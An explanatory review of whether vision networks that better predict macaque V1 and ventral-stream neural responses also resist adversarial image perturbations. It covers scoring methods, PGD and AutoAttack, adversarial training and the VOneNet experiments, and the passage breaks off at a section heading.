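# Do brain-likeness scores predict adversarial robustness in vision models?

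## How brain-likeness and adversarial robustness are scored

An artificial neural network for vision is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "teapot". Most consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of activity in the layer below, and the network learns these weights from labelled photographs. ImageNet, the usual training set, holds over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks' internal activity predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a picture, and even early versions did this better than any other model neuroscientists had. Yet an attacker can compute a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network label a dog "teapot".

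People don't make the mistakes that adversarial images cause in vision networks, so the networks that most resemble the brain may also be the hardest to attack. Testing this requires a score for resemblance to the brain, a score for resistance to attack, and a statistic that relates the two across many networks. Each involves choices that can change the result.

### The ventral stream

The ventral stream is the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition in primates. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A V1 neuron responds to simple features in a small patch of the visual field, such as an edge at a particular angle. Neurons in later areas respond to larger patches and more complex features. Modellers have emphasised texture in V2, curvature in V4 and faces in IT.

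Most of the data come from electrodes in macaque monkeys. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) explain in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* that this is because electrodes give the most direct measurement available and the human ventral stream looks nearly identical to the monkey's.

### Neural predictivity, step by step

Neural predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of a network layer's activations predicts real neurons' responses to images not used to fit the weights. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, for example, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) showed two macaques 7,250 greyscale images, consisting of 1,450 photographs and four synthetic textures derived from each. Each image appeared for 60 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. The team counted each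 neuron's electrical spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. They isolated 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variation in spike counts. Even among those, the image accounted for only 28.5% of the variation on average, and no model based on the image alone could predict the rest.

The experimenter then feeds the same images to the network and stores the activations. The monkey sees each image at a size measured in degrees of visual angle, but the network's input is measured only in pixels, so the experimenter must choose how many degrees that input spans. Cadena and colleagues chose 6.4 degrees. Dapello, Marques and colleagues chose 8 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. When Cadena and colleagues rescaled their images, the layer that best matched V1 changed.

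A network's score also depends on which layer is compared with the brain. In VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over the image), Cadena and colleagues found that the first layer captured 31% of the explainable variance in V1 responses. The fifth layer captured 51.6%, and performance fell steadily after that. Researchers usually test many layers and report the best, so a network's "V1 score" is normally the score of its most V1-like layer, and deeper networks have more layers to choose from.

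Then the experimenter fits a linear map from the layer to each neuron:

$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists one neuron's responses to the images, $X$ holds the activations (one row per image, one column per unit), $w$ holds the weights to find, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Researchers don't expect individual units to match individual neurons, so they allow any weighted sum of units. They don't allow further nonlinear processing, because a flexible enough readout could do the visual processing itself and make any network score well. They call the network together with its fitted readout an encoding model.

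Ordinary regression works poorly here because a layer has far more units than the experiment has images. The best VGG-19 layer in the Cadena study produced 25,600 activations per image. Without constraints on the weights, the fit captured 33% of the explainable variance, and adding penalties that pushed most weights towards zero raised this to 52%. Changing only the fitting procedure made as much difference as switching from a bad layer to a good one.

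The standard way to constrain the regression comes from *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), the preprint that launched the scoring platform of that name. They first compress a layer's activations to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most over a set of ImageNet photographs. They then use partial least squares regression (PLS) to find 25 combinations of these components that vary together with the neural responses, and predict the responses from those combinations. The main alternative is ridge regression, which keeps every unit but penalises large weights. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) describes a Stanford teaching toolkit that uses ridge regression by default.

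Finally, the experimenter tests the fit on held-out images. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) fitted on a random 75% of the images, predicted responses to the other 25%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. For each neuron, they computed the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A typical summary score is the median correlation across neurons within each split, averaged over splits.

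### Correcting for noise

Show a monkey the same image twice and a neuron will fire differently, so even a perfect model of the neuron could not reach a correlation of 1. To allow for this, experimenters split the repeated showings of each image into two halves, average within each half, and correlate the halves over images. Call that correlation $h$. Each half contains only half the data and so understates how reliable the full average is. The Spearman–Brown formula makes up the difference:

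$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

The corrected score is the raw correlation divided by $\sqrt{\rho}$.

As an invented example, if the halves correlate at 0.47, then $\rho = 0.94/1.47 \approx 0.64$, and its square root is 0.80. If the network's predictions correlate with the recorded responses at 0.48, the corrected score is $0.48/0.80 = 0.60$. Squaring the correlation gives explained variance, the share of variation in the responses that the predictions account for, which is 23% before correction and 36% after.

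In the V1 data that Kong and colleagues used (the Cadena recordings again), the median reliability was 0.428, so for a neuron at the median the correction multiplies the raw correlation by about 1.5. The correction cannot change which of two networks predicts a given neuron better, because it multiplies both correlations by the same factor. But it does change the absolute score, and any error in the reliability estimate carries over into that score.

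Cadena and colleagues corrected in a different way. They subtracted the noise variance from both the prediction error and the total variance:

$$\text{FEV} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum (y-\hat{y})^2 - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\text{Var}[y] - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

FEV is the fraction of explainable variance explained, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance in responses to repeated showings of the same image. If a neuron's total variance is 10, its noise variance 6 and the mean squared error 8, then the explainable variance is 10 − 6 = 4, the model misses 8 − 6 = 2 of it, and FEV is 0.5. A corrected correlation of 0.7 describes roughly as good a fit, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. A 0.5 from one study and a 0.7 from another may therefore describe similar fits, depending on which quantity each study reports.

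### Tuning and similarity matrices

Two other methods are also called brain alignment. One compares tuning, the features that units and neurons prefer. Kong and colleagues generated 1,000 Gabor patches (striped blobs that fade out at the edges) in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. Spatial frequency is how fine the stripes are, in cycles per degree of visual angle. For each filter in a layer, they found the frequency that produced the strongest response, then compared the distribution of these preferences with one measured earlier in macaque V1. The score is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the monkey's cells but only 35% of the network's units prefer frequencies below some value, and that is the largest gap, the score is 0.75.

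This procedure compares tuning distributions without fitting anything, so it counts units that resemble no neuron. In a predictivity test, the readout can assign near-zero weight to thousands of such units without lowering the score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also skips the fitting. The experimenter computes how differently the network responds to each pair of images, which gives a matrix of dissimilarities. The brain recordings give a second matrix over the same pairs, and the score is the correlation between the two matrices. RSA therefore compares which images the network and the brain treat as alike, and does not predict the responses of individual neurons.

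A score that pairs one layer with one brain area may fail to tell networks apart. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) ran a standard pipeline of this kind on functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen, of people watching short videos. A broad range of vision models looked equivalent. The paper then applied a stricter test, in which a model aligned to one brain area must also reproduce that area's pattern of similarity to the other areas. Brains of different people passed easily, but even top-ranked models often failed. If this also holds for electrode recordings in monkeys, part of the spread in predictivity scores reflects small differences among networks that all depart from the brain in some larger way.

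### What Brain-Score averages

Brain-Score is an open platform that scores networks submitted by researchers. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, it began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project and now compares vision and language models with brain activity and human behaviour over dozens of datasets. Each benchmark consists of a dataset and a fixed procedure for comparing a model with it. In 2018 the overall score was the mean of three numbers: how well the network predicted the activity of 88 V4 neurons, how well it predicted the activity of 168 IT neurons, and a behavioural score for how closely its pattern of confusions, image by image, matched that of 1,472 people doing the same recognition task online.

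The structure has since grown to three groups of benchmarks, which Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) describe in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* The neural group covers V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural group compares models' errors with those of humans or monkeys, and the engineering group includes measures such as plain ImageNet accuracy. The headline score is the arithmetic mean of only the neural and behavioural scores.

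Even within one visual area, the benchmarks measure different things. For V1, the list used in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) contains one PLS predictivity benchmark, one comparison of similarity matrices, and about twenty comparisons of tuning. For V4 and IT, most of the benchmarks measure PLS predictivity. A "V1 score" from the platform and a "V1 explained variance" from a paper can therefore be quite different measurements.

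Behavioural scores dominate the overall brain-likeness score, which is a plain mean, because they are higher and vary more than neural scores. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores alone accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores alone for 33.33% (the shares overlap, so they need not sum to 100). The two networks with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. The metrics are also only weakly correlated, averaging 0.198 across 80 networks that had complete results on 69 metrics. Schrimpf and colleagues defended equal weights in 2020 because any other weighting seemed arbitrary, and suggested averaging within each brain area first. That would still combine weakly related measurements. A claim that one network is "more brain-like" is therefore hard to interpret without the brain area, dataset and metric.

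### Attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network err. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the change and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The perturbation's size may not exceed the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ determines how that size is measured. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, and under the $L_1$ norm, to the sum of the absolute changes.

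A typical ImageNet network takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Attacks usually scale these values to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so one level is 1/255 on this scale. Dapello and colleagues, and later Kong and colleagues, used an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/1020, which lets an attacker change every value by up to a quarter of a level. Their $L_2$ budget of 0.15, spread evenly, changes every value by about a tenth of a level. Their $L_1$ budget of 40 would let an attacker change 40 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

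These budgets are deliberately tiny. Kong and colleagues note that larger ones would push most networks down to chance, and if every network scores zero, the scores cannot correlate with anything. Hoak and colleagues kept their budgets between 0.25/255 and 1/255 for the same reason. The resulting scores therefore measure resistance only to very weak attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack that changes each image by no more than a stated amount. If a network gets 760 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attack within that limit makes it misclassify 450 of those, its robust accuracy is 31%. The figure also depends on the attack, because a weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find.

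The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, PGD (which, despite the name, climbs the loss). It is a white-box attack: the attacker knows all the network's weights and can compute the gradient, that is, how the loss would respond to a slight change in each colour value. In the $L_\infty$ version each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta, y))\big)$$

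The attack changes every colour value by a step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, clips any total change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Kong and colleagues took 20 steps of one tenth of the budget each, which is enough to move a value from one edge of the allowed range to the other.

PGD needs useful gradients, and some networks don't provide them. A network that adds random noise to its own activations gives a different gradient each time, and a network whose loss has flat or jagged regions may give gradients that don't help the attack. This is called gradient masking. The attack fails and reported robust accuracy goes up, though damaging perturbations still exist and a different attack would find them. Dapello and colleagues, who worked with a noisy network, guarded against this by averaging ten gradient samples at every step. They also checked that longer attacks did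 more damage and that increasing the perturbation budget eventually drove accuracy to 0%. If accuracy had levelled off above zero under enormous perturbations, the attack would have been broken.

Such checks catch many failures, but they still rely on gradients. AutoAttack, which Hoak and colleagues describe as the de facto standard, runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the network classify it differently. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a network can't defend against it merely by hiding them. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that increase the loss.

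### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

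$\Delta$ is the set of perturbations within budget, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, which a few steps of PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to start over at every training step, so with $K$ attack steps, training can take $K+1$ times as long as normal.

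Adversarially trained networks keep much of their accuracy under attacks that reduce the accuracy of standard networks (those trained only on ordinary images) to almost nothing. But they lose some accuracy on clean images, and as Dapello and colleagues note, they resist attacks under the kind of constraint used in training better than attacks under other kinds. Two of the adversarially trained networks in that study had trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255, which are 16 and 32 times the $L_\infty$ budget of the test, so the test barely reduced their accuracy.

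### A correlation over many networks

To relate the two scores, a researcher assembles a model pool, the set of networks to compare, and plots each network as one dot, with neural predictivity on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical. Pearson's $r$ then measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). This $r$ is computed across networks, whereas the $r$ inside a predictivity score is computed across images and measures how well one network predicts one neuron.

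$R^2$ is the share of the variation in robust accuracy explained by the best-fitting straight line. With a single predictor it equals $r$ squared, so it drops the sign of $r$ and is much closer to zero than $r$ when the correlation is weak. The first study of this kind, by Dapello and colleagues, found $r = 0.85$ between V1 explained variance and robust accuracy over 30 networks, or an $R^2$ of about 0.72. Hoak and colleagues, using averaged neural scores for 144 networks, found an $R^2$ of at most 0.094, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.31.

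A high $r$ over a pool of networks does not show that raising one score would raise the other, because the mix of networks in the pool can produce the correlation. For example, eight standard networks might have V1 scores averaging 0.30 (standard deviation 0.02) and robust accuracies averaging 20% (standard deviation 5 points), with no relation between the two. Adding two adversarially trained networks that both score 0.38 on V1 and 60% under attack would give an $r$ of 0.84 over all ten. Picking the most V1-like of the eight standard networks would still bring no gain in robustness.

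In that example a third factor, adversarial training, changes both scores, and other factors could do the same. A network that ignores very fine detail might match V1 better, because few V1 cells prefer fine detail, and might also resist attacks that rely on fine detail. The match to V1 would then be a side effect of ignoring fine detail, which one could also achieve by blurring images, without any recordings from monkeys. The models being compared are also not independent data points. A pool with several ResNets of different depths, all trained on the same photographs, contains less evidence than its size suggests, so the usual significance test, which assumes independence, will make the correlation look more significant than it is.

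Each causal direction needs a different intervention to test it. Training one architecture twice, once normally and once adversarially, and then comparing the V1 scores shows how adversarial training affects the V1 match. Testing whether a better V1 match brings robustness requires improving the match by some other means and then attacking the resulting model.

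## Thirty networks compared with macaque V1

In 2020 Dapello and colleagues reported that, across 30 ImageNet networks, the ones that better predicted V1 neurons also kept more of their accuracy under adversarial attack. They then built a simulated V1 into the front of a network to test whether this would make it more robust. The correlation held in the checks they ran, though each check left some question unresolved. The simulated V1 made networks harder to attack, but most of that gain depended on random noise inside it, which V1 scores barely reflect.

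### The networks, the neurons and the attacks

All 30 networks were convolutional, from families such as AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Three were adversarially trained ResNet-50s, two trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations (4/255 and 8/255) and one against $L_2$ perturbations of size 3. Most of the other 27 had ordinary ImageNet training. At least one of them, also a ResNet-50, was trained on restyled images and images with adversarially chosen noise, a method meant to help with grainy or degraded photographs.

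The neural data came from 102 V1 neurons in macaques that viewed 450 images, each 4 degrees across. The images were naturalistic textures and noise, with no photographs of objects. The team treated every network's input as spanning 8 degrees, so each image filled half the input's width. They fitted the readouts with partial least squares, using 10-fold cross-validation across images.

Robust accuracy was measured on different images, the ImageNet photographs the networks had learned to classify. The score was each network's average accuracy under PGD attacks with three budgets ($L_\infty$ of 1/1020, $L_2$ of 0.15 and $L_1$ of 40).

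### What each check rules out

Across all 30 networks, V1 explained variance correlated with robust accuracy at $r$ = 0.85 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹). The three adversarially trained networks lost little accuracy under attack and explained more V1 variance than any other network. Three such networks could produce a high $r$ by themselves, so the most informative check excludes them. Among the other 27 networks, $r$ was 0.73, and V1 explained variance accounted for 53% of the variation in robust accuracy, down from 72%. Adversarial training therefore can't be the whole explanation for the correlation.

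The 27 networks may establish this less firmly than the reported p-value of 0.00002 suggests. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 would run from about 0.48 to 0.87. But the paper names only eight families of network. If the 27 carried only as much information as eight independent networks, the same $r$ would have a p-value of about 0.04. The check also doesn't rule out that a third factor that differs between families, such as filter size, affects both scores.

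Differences in clean accuracy don't explain the correlation. They could have, because better classifiers might also predict V1 better, and a network that starts at 78% can lose 30 points under attack and still beat one that starts at 57% and loses 10. Dapello and colleagues therefore divided each network's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy, which gives the fraction of its accuracy that it keeps under attack. The correlation rose to 0.94.

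The rise is weaker evidence than it looks because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so dividing by clean accuracy pushes adversarially trained networks further above the rest. On a wider panel of attacks that included stronger ones, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 16.4%, keeping 22% of its clean accuracy. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of 4/255 fell from 62.4% to 52.3%, keeping 84%. The 0.94 figure covers all 30 networks, including the three that gain most from the division.

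A third check multiplied the attack budgets by four. The correlation was still 0.82, so it doesn't depend on one carefully chosen attack strength. But at the larger budgets, most standard networks failed on nearly every image, which left little room for their scores to differ. The three adversarially trained networks must therefore have supplied much of the correlation. The 0.73 correlation does show a trend among standard networks, but only under a very weak attack. Neither result shows that V1 predictivity distinguishes more robust standard networks from less robust ones under stronger attacks.

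PGD itself is a smaller worry for these 30 networks, since it tends to work reasonably well on networks without noise or unusual components. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and tested it on an adversarially trained ImageNet network from the same public library that Dapello and colleagues used. AutoAttack lowered the network's robust accuracy at 4/255 from the published 33.4% to 27.6%. An error of about six points matters for a leaderboard, but it's small compared with the gap between this network and the standard ones, which would score close to zero at that budget.

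The high V1 scores of the adversarially trained networks raise the reverse possibility, that learning to withstand attacks makes a network more like V1. Kong and colleagues studied this question in 2022 using forty networks. Dapello and colleagues instead tried to make a network robust by making it more like V1.

### VOneNet as a causal test

A VOneNet is an ordinary network with its first block swapped for a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock. Training never changes the VOneBlock's weights. It works in three stages:

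1. A bank of Gabor filters scans the image. The team drew the filters' orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in primate V1.
2. Each of 512 channels then applies the response rule of one of two V1 cell types. Half act as simple cells, which respond only when the stripes line up with the filter, and half as complex cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall.
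3. Random noise goes onto every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. This imitates real neurons, whose spike counts vary from one showing of a picture to the next by about as much as their mean. The team scaled the activations so that the average response to an image was 0.324 spikes, the figure for macaque neurons in a 25-millisecond window. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57 and is larger than the signal.

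The rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way. The noise stays on both during training and afterwards.

This front end explained 0.375 of the variance in the 102 V1 neurons, more than any standard network in the pool and in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained ones. The choice of filters mattered, since a Gabor bank with the parameters that Cadena and colleagues used in 2019 explained only 0.296.

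On the wider panel of attacks, a ResNet-50 with the VOneBlock kept 51.1% accuracy, against 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy was 71.7%, about four points below the ordinary network's. The VOneBlock also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the ventral stream, more robust. This seems to be the kind of experiment needed to test whether the correlation is causal, since the team raised V1 predictivity without any adversarial training and robustness went up.

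Because the VOneBlock changes several things at once, Dapello and colleagues trained six variants of the ResNet-50 version, each with one part removed or altered, to find out which changes mattered. The table shows each variant's change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Part removed or altered | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measured filter distributions replaced by uniform ones | +0.4 | −0.5 |
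| Filters for fine detail removed (above 2 cycles per degree) | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Filters for coarse detail removed (below 2 cycles per degree) | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Complex cells removed | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| Simple cells removed | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Noise removed | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Without noise, the VOneNet's accuracy under attack fell some 30 points to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. Yet according to the paper's discussion, the VOneNets with and without noise explained V1 responses about equally well. This is probably because a predictivity score measures how well a model matches a neuron's average response to each image, and noise doesn't change the average. The noiseless VOneNet also explained V1 about as well as the adversarially trained networks, but had less than half their accuracy under attack. These results suggest that V1 predictivity does not produce robustness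 by itself.

The first row of the table supports the same conclusion. Filters drawn uniformly from the same ranges match V1's population less closely, but the network built on them was just as robust to attacks (the change of +0.4 is well within its error of 0.8). A closer match does seem to help with ordinary image damage such as blur, snow and grain. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, switched the noise off and trained both kinds of front end four times each on a set of small photographs. Accuracy on damaged images was 8.7% lower, in relative terms, with the uniform filters than with the biological ones. They ran no adversarial attacks, so "robustness" in their title refers to image damage.

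The V1 filters still contribute something when combined with the noise. Dapello and colleagues added the same V1-style noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, with no Gabor filters. Averaged over attacked and damaged images, this gave less than half of the full VOneNet's improvement. Noise seems necessary for most of the gain, and V1-like filters seem to make the noise more useful.

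The noise does not have to resemble V1's, however. In a follow-up, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) replaced the neuron-like noise with Gaussian noise of one fixed size for every unit, and the network was only marginally less robust. They also added Gaussian noise to a speech-recognition network that had nothing resembling V1, just after the stage that imitates the ear. They chose the noise level by trying several, without using neural recordings. The noisy network withstood attacks on the sound almost as well as an adversarially trained one.

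The same study compared how the two kinds of robust network process perturbed images. The team made 50 slightly perturbed versions of each of 100 photographs and tracked the resulting cloud of activity patterns through the layers. In adversarially trained networks the cloud stayed about the same size, so a small change to the image remained a small change inside the network. In VOneNets it grew, as it does in a standard ResNet-50. VOneNets are protected by their noise, which spreads the responses to each clean image over a cloud of its own. Weakly perturbed versions of the image land inside that cloud, where later layers can't easily tell them from the original. Stronger perturbations land outside it, and accuracy drops. A VOneNet without noise behaved like the standard networks in this analysis. Adversarially trained networks and VOneNets therefore have similar V1 scores and similar accuracy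 under weak attacks, but their robustness comes from different mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with V1-likeness being the common cause.

*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a standard wavelet transform with no tuned parameters, followed by uniform Gaussian noise, was much more robust than the VOneBlock, a front end fitted to V1, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. The wavelet filters were not based on monkey recordings. CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than ImageNet, but the paper compares the two front ends directly.

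### The dispute over VOne networks and AutoAttack

All of this assumes that the VOneNets' accuracy under attack reflects real robustness, which Hoak and colleagues doubt. They dropped all seven VOne networks from their later survey (144 networks scored on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks) because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. They suggested that earlier findings of robustness in these networks "could have been due to overestimated robustness".

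Past results for noisy defences support the suspicion. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to recheck nine published results for networks with a random component. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine, and by more than ten points in seven. Gradients can also be masked without noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a differentiable front end and almost no robustness. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced their accuracy by only a few percent, while an attack designed to get around the masking succeeded nearly every time.

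Dapello and colleagues knew of the problem, so they wrote the noise in a form that lets gradients pass through it, averaged gradients, and checked that longer and stronger attacks did more damage, down to 0% accuracy. By contrast, long gradient attacks barely reduced the accuracy of the networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. The 2021 follow-up to Dapello and colleagues' paper repeated their controls with 64 steps and eight gradient samples per step. Adding more samples or random starting points made no significant difference.

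Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off and attacked the network, which kept more than half of its gain in robustness. With the noise off, the same image gives the same gradient every time, so noisy gradients can't account for that part of the gain. Training with noise seems to have made the later layers less sensitive to small disturbances.

None of these controls proves that the reported figure is accurate, because any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The drop to 0% accuracy at a large budget shows that the gradients carry useful information, but PGD could still miss many adversarial perturbations at the small budgets used for the headline numbers.

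The exclusion from the survey doesn't show whether a network is robust, though, because a network that AutoAttack cannot run on has no AutoAttack score. The failure also has an ordinary explanation. The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a network gives the same answer each time. Its attacks usually stop at the first wrong answer, which a noisy network may give by chance, so the perturbation they find can fail on the next try. Croce and Hein used a separate procedure for noisy networks. It averages 20 gradients and leaves out FAB, because noise easily undoes the barely sufficient changes that FAB finds. The public leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack doesn't accept noisy networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that such a network's answer can change between runs and that noise makes standard attacks much less effective.

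For that last reason, even a successful run could have been misleading. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that networks that randomly transform their input kept higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under an attack designed for them. High accuracy under AutoAttack would therefore be weak evidence that a VOneNet is robust, though low accuracy would still indicate vulnerability.

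The closest thing to an independent measurement is in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys*, which used attacks adapted to the defence and found the VOneBlock's robustness "relatively weak (though non-zero)" at the budgets usual for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard in RobustBench allows $L_\infty$ changes of 8/255, 32 times the 1/1020 budget in the 30-network study. If the noise hides only small perturbations, as the 2021 analysis suggests, a VOneNet should do well at the smaller budget and poorly at the usual one, which would be consistent with both results.

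The dispute over the size of the effect doesn't change the correlation over 30 networks, because Dapello and colleagues plotted the VOneNet beside the others but left it out of the calculation. The dispute could undermine the causal test, though. If a better attack erased the VOneNet's advantage, a high V1 score would have brought no robustness even with the noise on. If the advantage held up, the 30-point loss from removing the noise would still be a reason not to credit it to the V1 score.

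## Forty networks and the effect of adversarial training on the V1 match

Dapello and colleagues tried to make networks robust by giving them a V1-like front end. Kong and colleagues began with networks whose training had already made them robust, and found that these predicted V1 better than ordinary networks did, both across a pool of 40 networks and in matched pairs with the same architecture. Kong and colleagues then looked for the reason in how the robust networks spread their activity over coarse and fine features, and in the spatial frequencies their units prefer. Later experiments have cast doubt on both explanations.

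### The forty networks

Twenty-six of the networks had no training for robustness. They ranged from AlexNet and VGG to small networks designed for phones, and included a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The other 14 were trained to withstand perturbations. Eleven came from a public collection of adversarially trained networks, and three were ResNet-50s trained by related methods. One method, TRADES, penalises a network when its output for a perturbed image differs from its output for the original. Another is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation and builds up each perturbation over several training steps on the same images. The third, input gradient regularisation, penalises a network when its loss changes steeply around an image.

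For V1, the team used the 166 macaque neurons that Cadena and colleagues had recorded, and kept the 6,250 images that had been shown at least twice per neuron. They cropped each image, shrank it to 40 × 40 pixels and surrounded it with a blank border, so the picture filled about 3% of a typical network's input. They measured robust accuracy on 50,000 full-size ImageNet photographs, under the same three very small attack budgets as the 2020 study.

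Robust accuracy correlated with V1 predictivity at R = 0.772 (p < 0.001) using partial least squares, which accounts for 60% of the variation in robust accuracy, and at R = 0.696 using ridge regression, which accounts for 48%. Dapello and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.85 with other neurons and other images, so the correlation doesn't depend on one set of recordings. Their result is a weaker check on the rest of the design, because both studies used the same attacks and many of the same network families.

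### How two groups can produce a correlation

The mix of networks in this pool could by itself produce a correlation as large as 0.772. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pool is robustly trained, and that these networks score higher than the standard ones on both measures, by $d$ within-group standard deviations. Inside each group the two scores are unrelated. The correlation over the whole pool is then

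$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1+p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two scores, which comes entirely from the gap between the groups. The denominator is the total variance of each score, which is 1 for the spread within a group plus the same gap term.

With 14 robust networks out of 40, $p$ is 0.35 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.2275. A gap of three standard deviations gives 2.05/3.05, or about 0.67, and a gap of four gives 3.64/4.64, or about 0.78. A gap of slightly less than four would give the reported 0.772.

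The gaps needn't be equal. The gap in robust accuracy is probably larger, because adversarial training directly targets robust accuracy. If that gap is so large that the spread within each group hardly matters, a gap of about two and a half standard deviations in V1 predictivity is enough to produce 0.77.

Kong and colleagues report a single correlation across all 40 networks, which could arise with or without a real trend among the standard networks. A correlation over the 26 standard networks alone would help show whether there is one. The corresponding figure in the 2020 study was 0.73.

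### The matched pairs

The pool also contains pairs of networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and one with robust training. Kong and colleagues looked most closely at two of these pairs. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against $L_2$ perturbations of up to 3, and the robust ResNet-18 against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.5/255. In both pairs, the adversarially trained network predicted V1 better (p < 0.01). In the ResNet-50 pair, the improvement held for most neurons.

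The matched pairs are stronger evidence than the correlation. Networks in a pool differ in depth, filter size and number of units, and any of these could affect both scores. These properties are the same for both networks in a matched pair, so they can't explain why one predicts V1 better. The pairs are evidence that robust training leads to brain-likeness, but they don't show that brain-likeness leads to robustness.

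The comparison is also not quite a controlled experiment. The standard networks came from the PyTorch software library and the adversarially trained ones from a separate research release, so other details of training may differ. The p-value comes from resampling the 166 neurons 10,000 times. It tests whether the result would hold for other neurons like these, but not whether it would hold for another training run of the same two networks, since each condition had only one run.

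Kong and colleagues compared networks trained against $L_2$ perturbations of increasing size. V1 predictivity rose until the perturbation size reached 0.5 and then levelled off, although training against larger perturbations should protect a network against larger attacks. The ResNet-50 in the main comparison was trained with perturbations six times larger than 0.5.

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* confirms, in a separate comparison of V1 models, that weak adversarial training improves the V1 match. A ResNet-50 trained against $L_2$ perturbations of only 0.1 reached a correlation of 0.7184 with V1 responses, making it one of the two best models. Larger perturbations in training made the match worse, whereas Kong and colleagues saw a plateau. The other top model, VGG-19, reached 0.7199 without adversarial training. Adversarial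 training can evidently raise an architecture's V1 score, but switching architectures can raise it just as much.

### Response variance and smoothness

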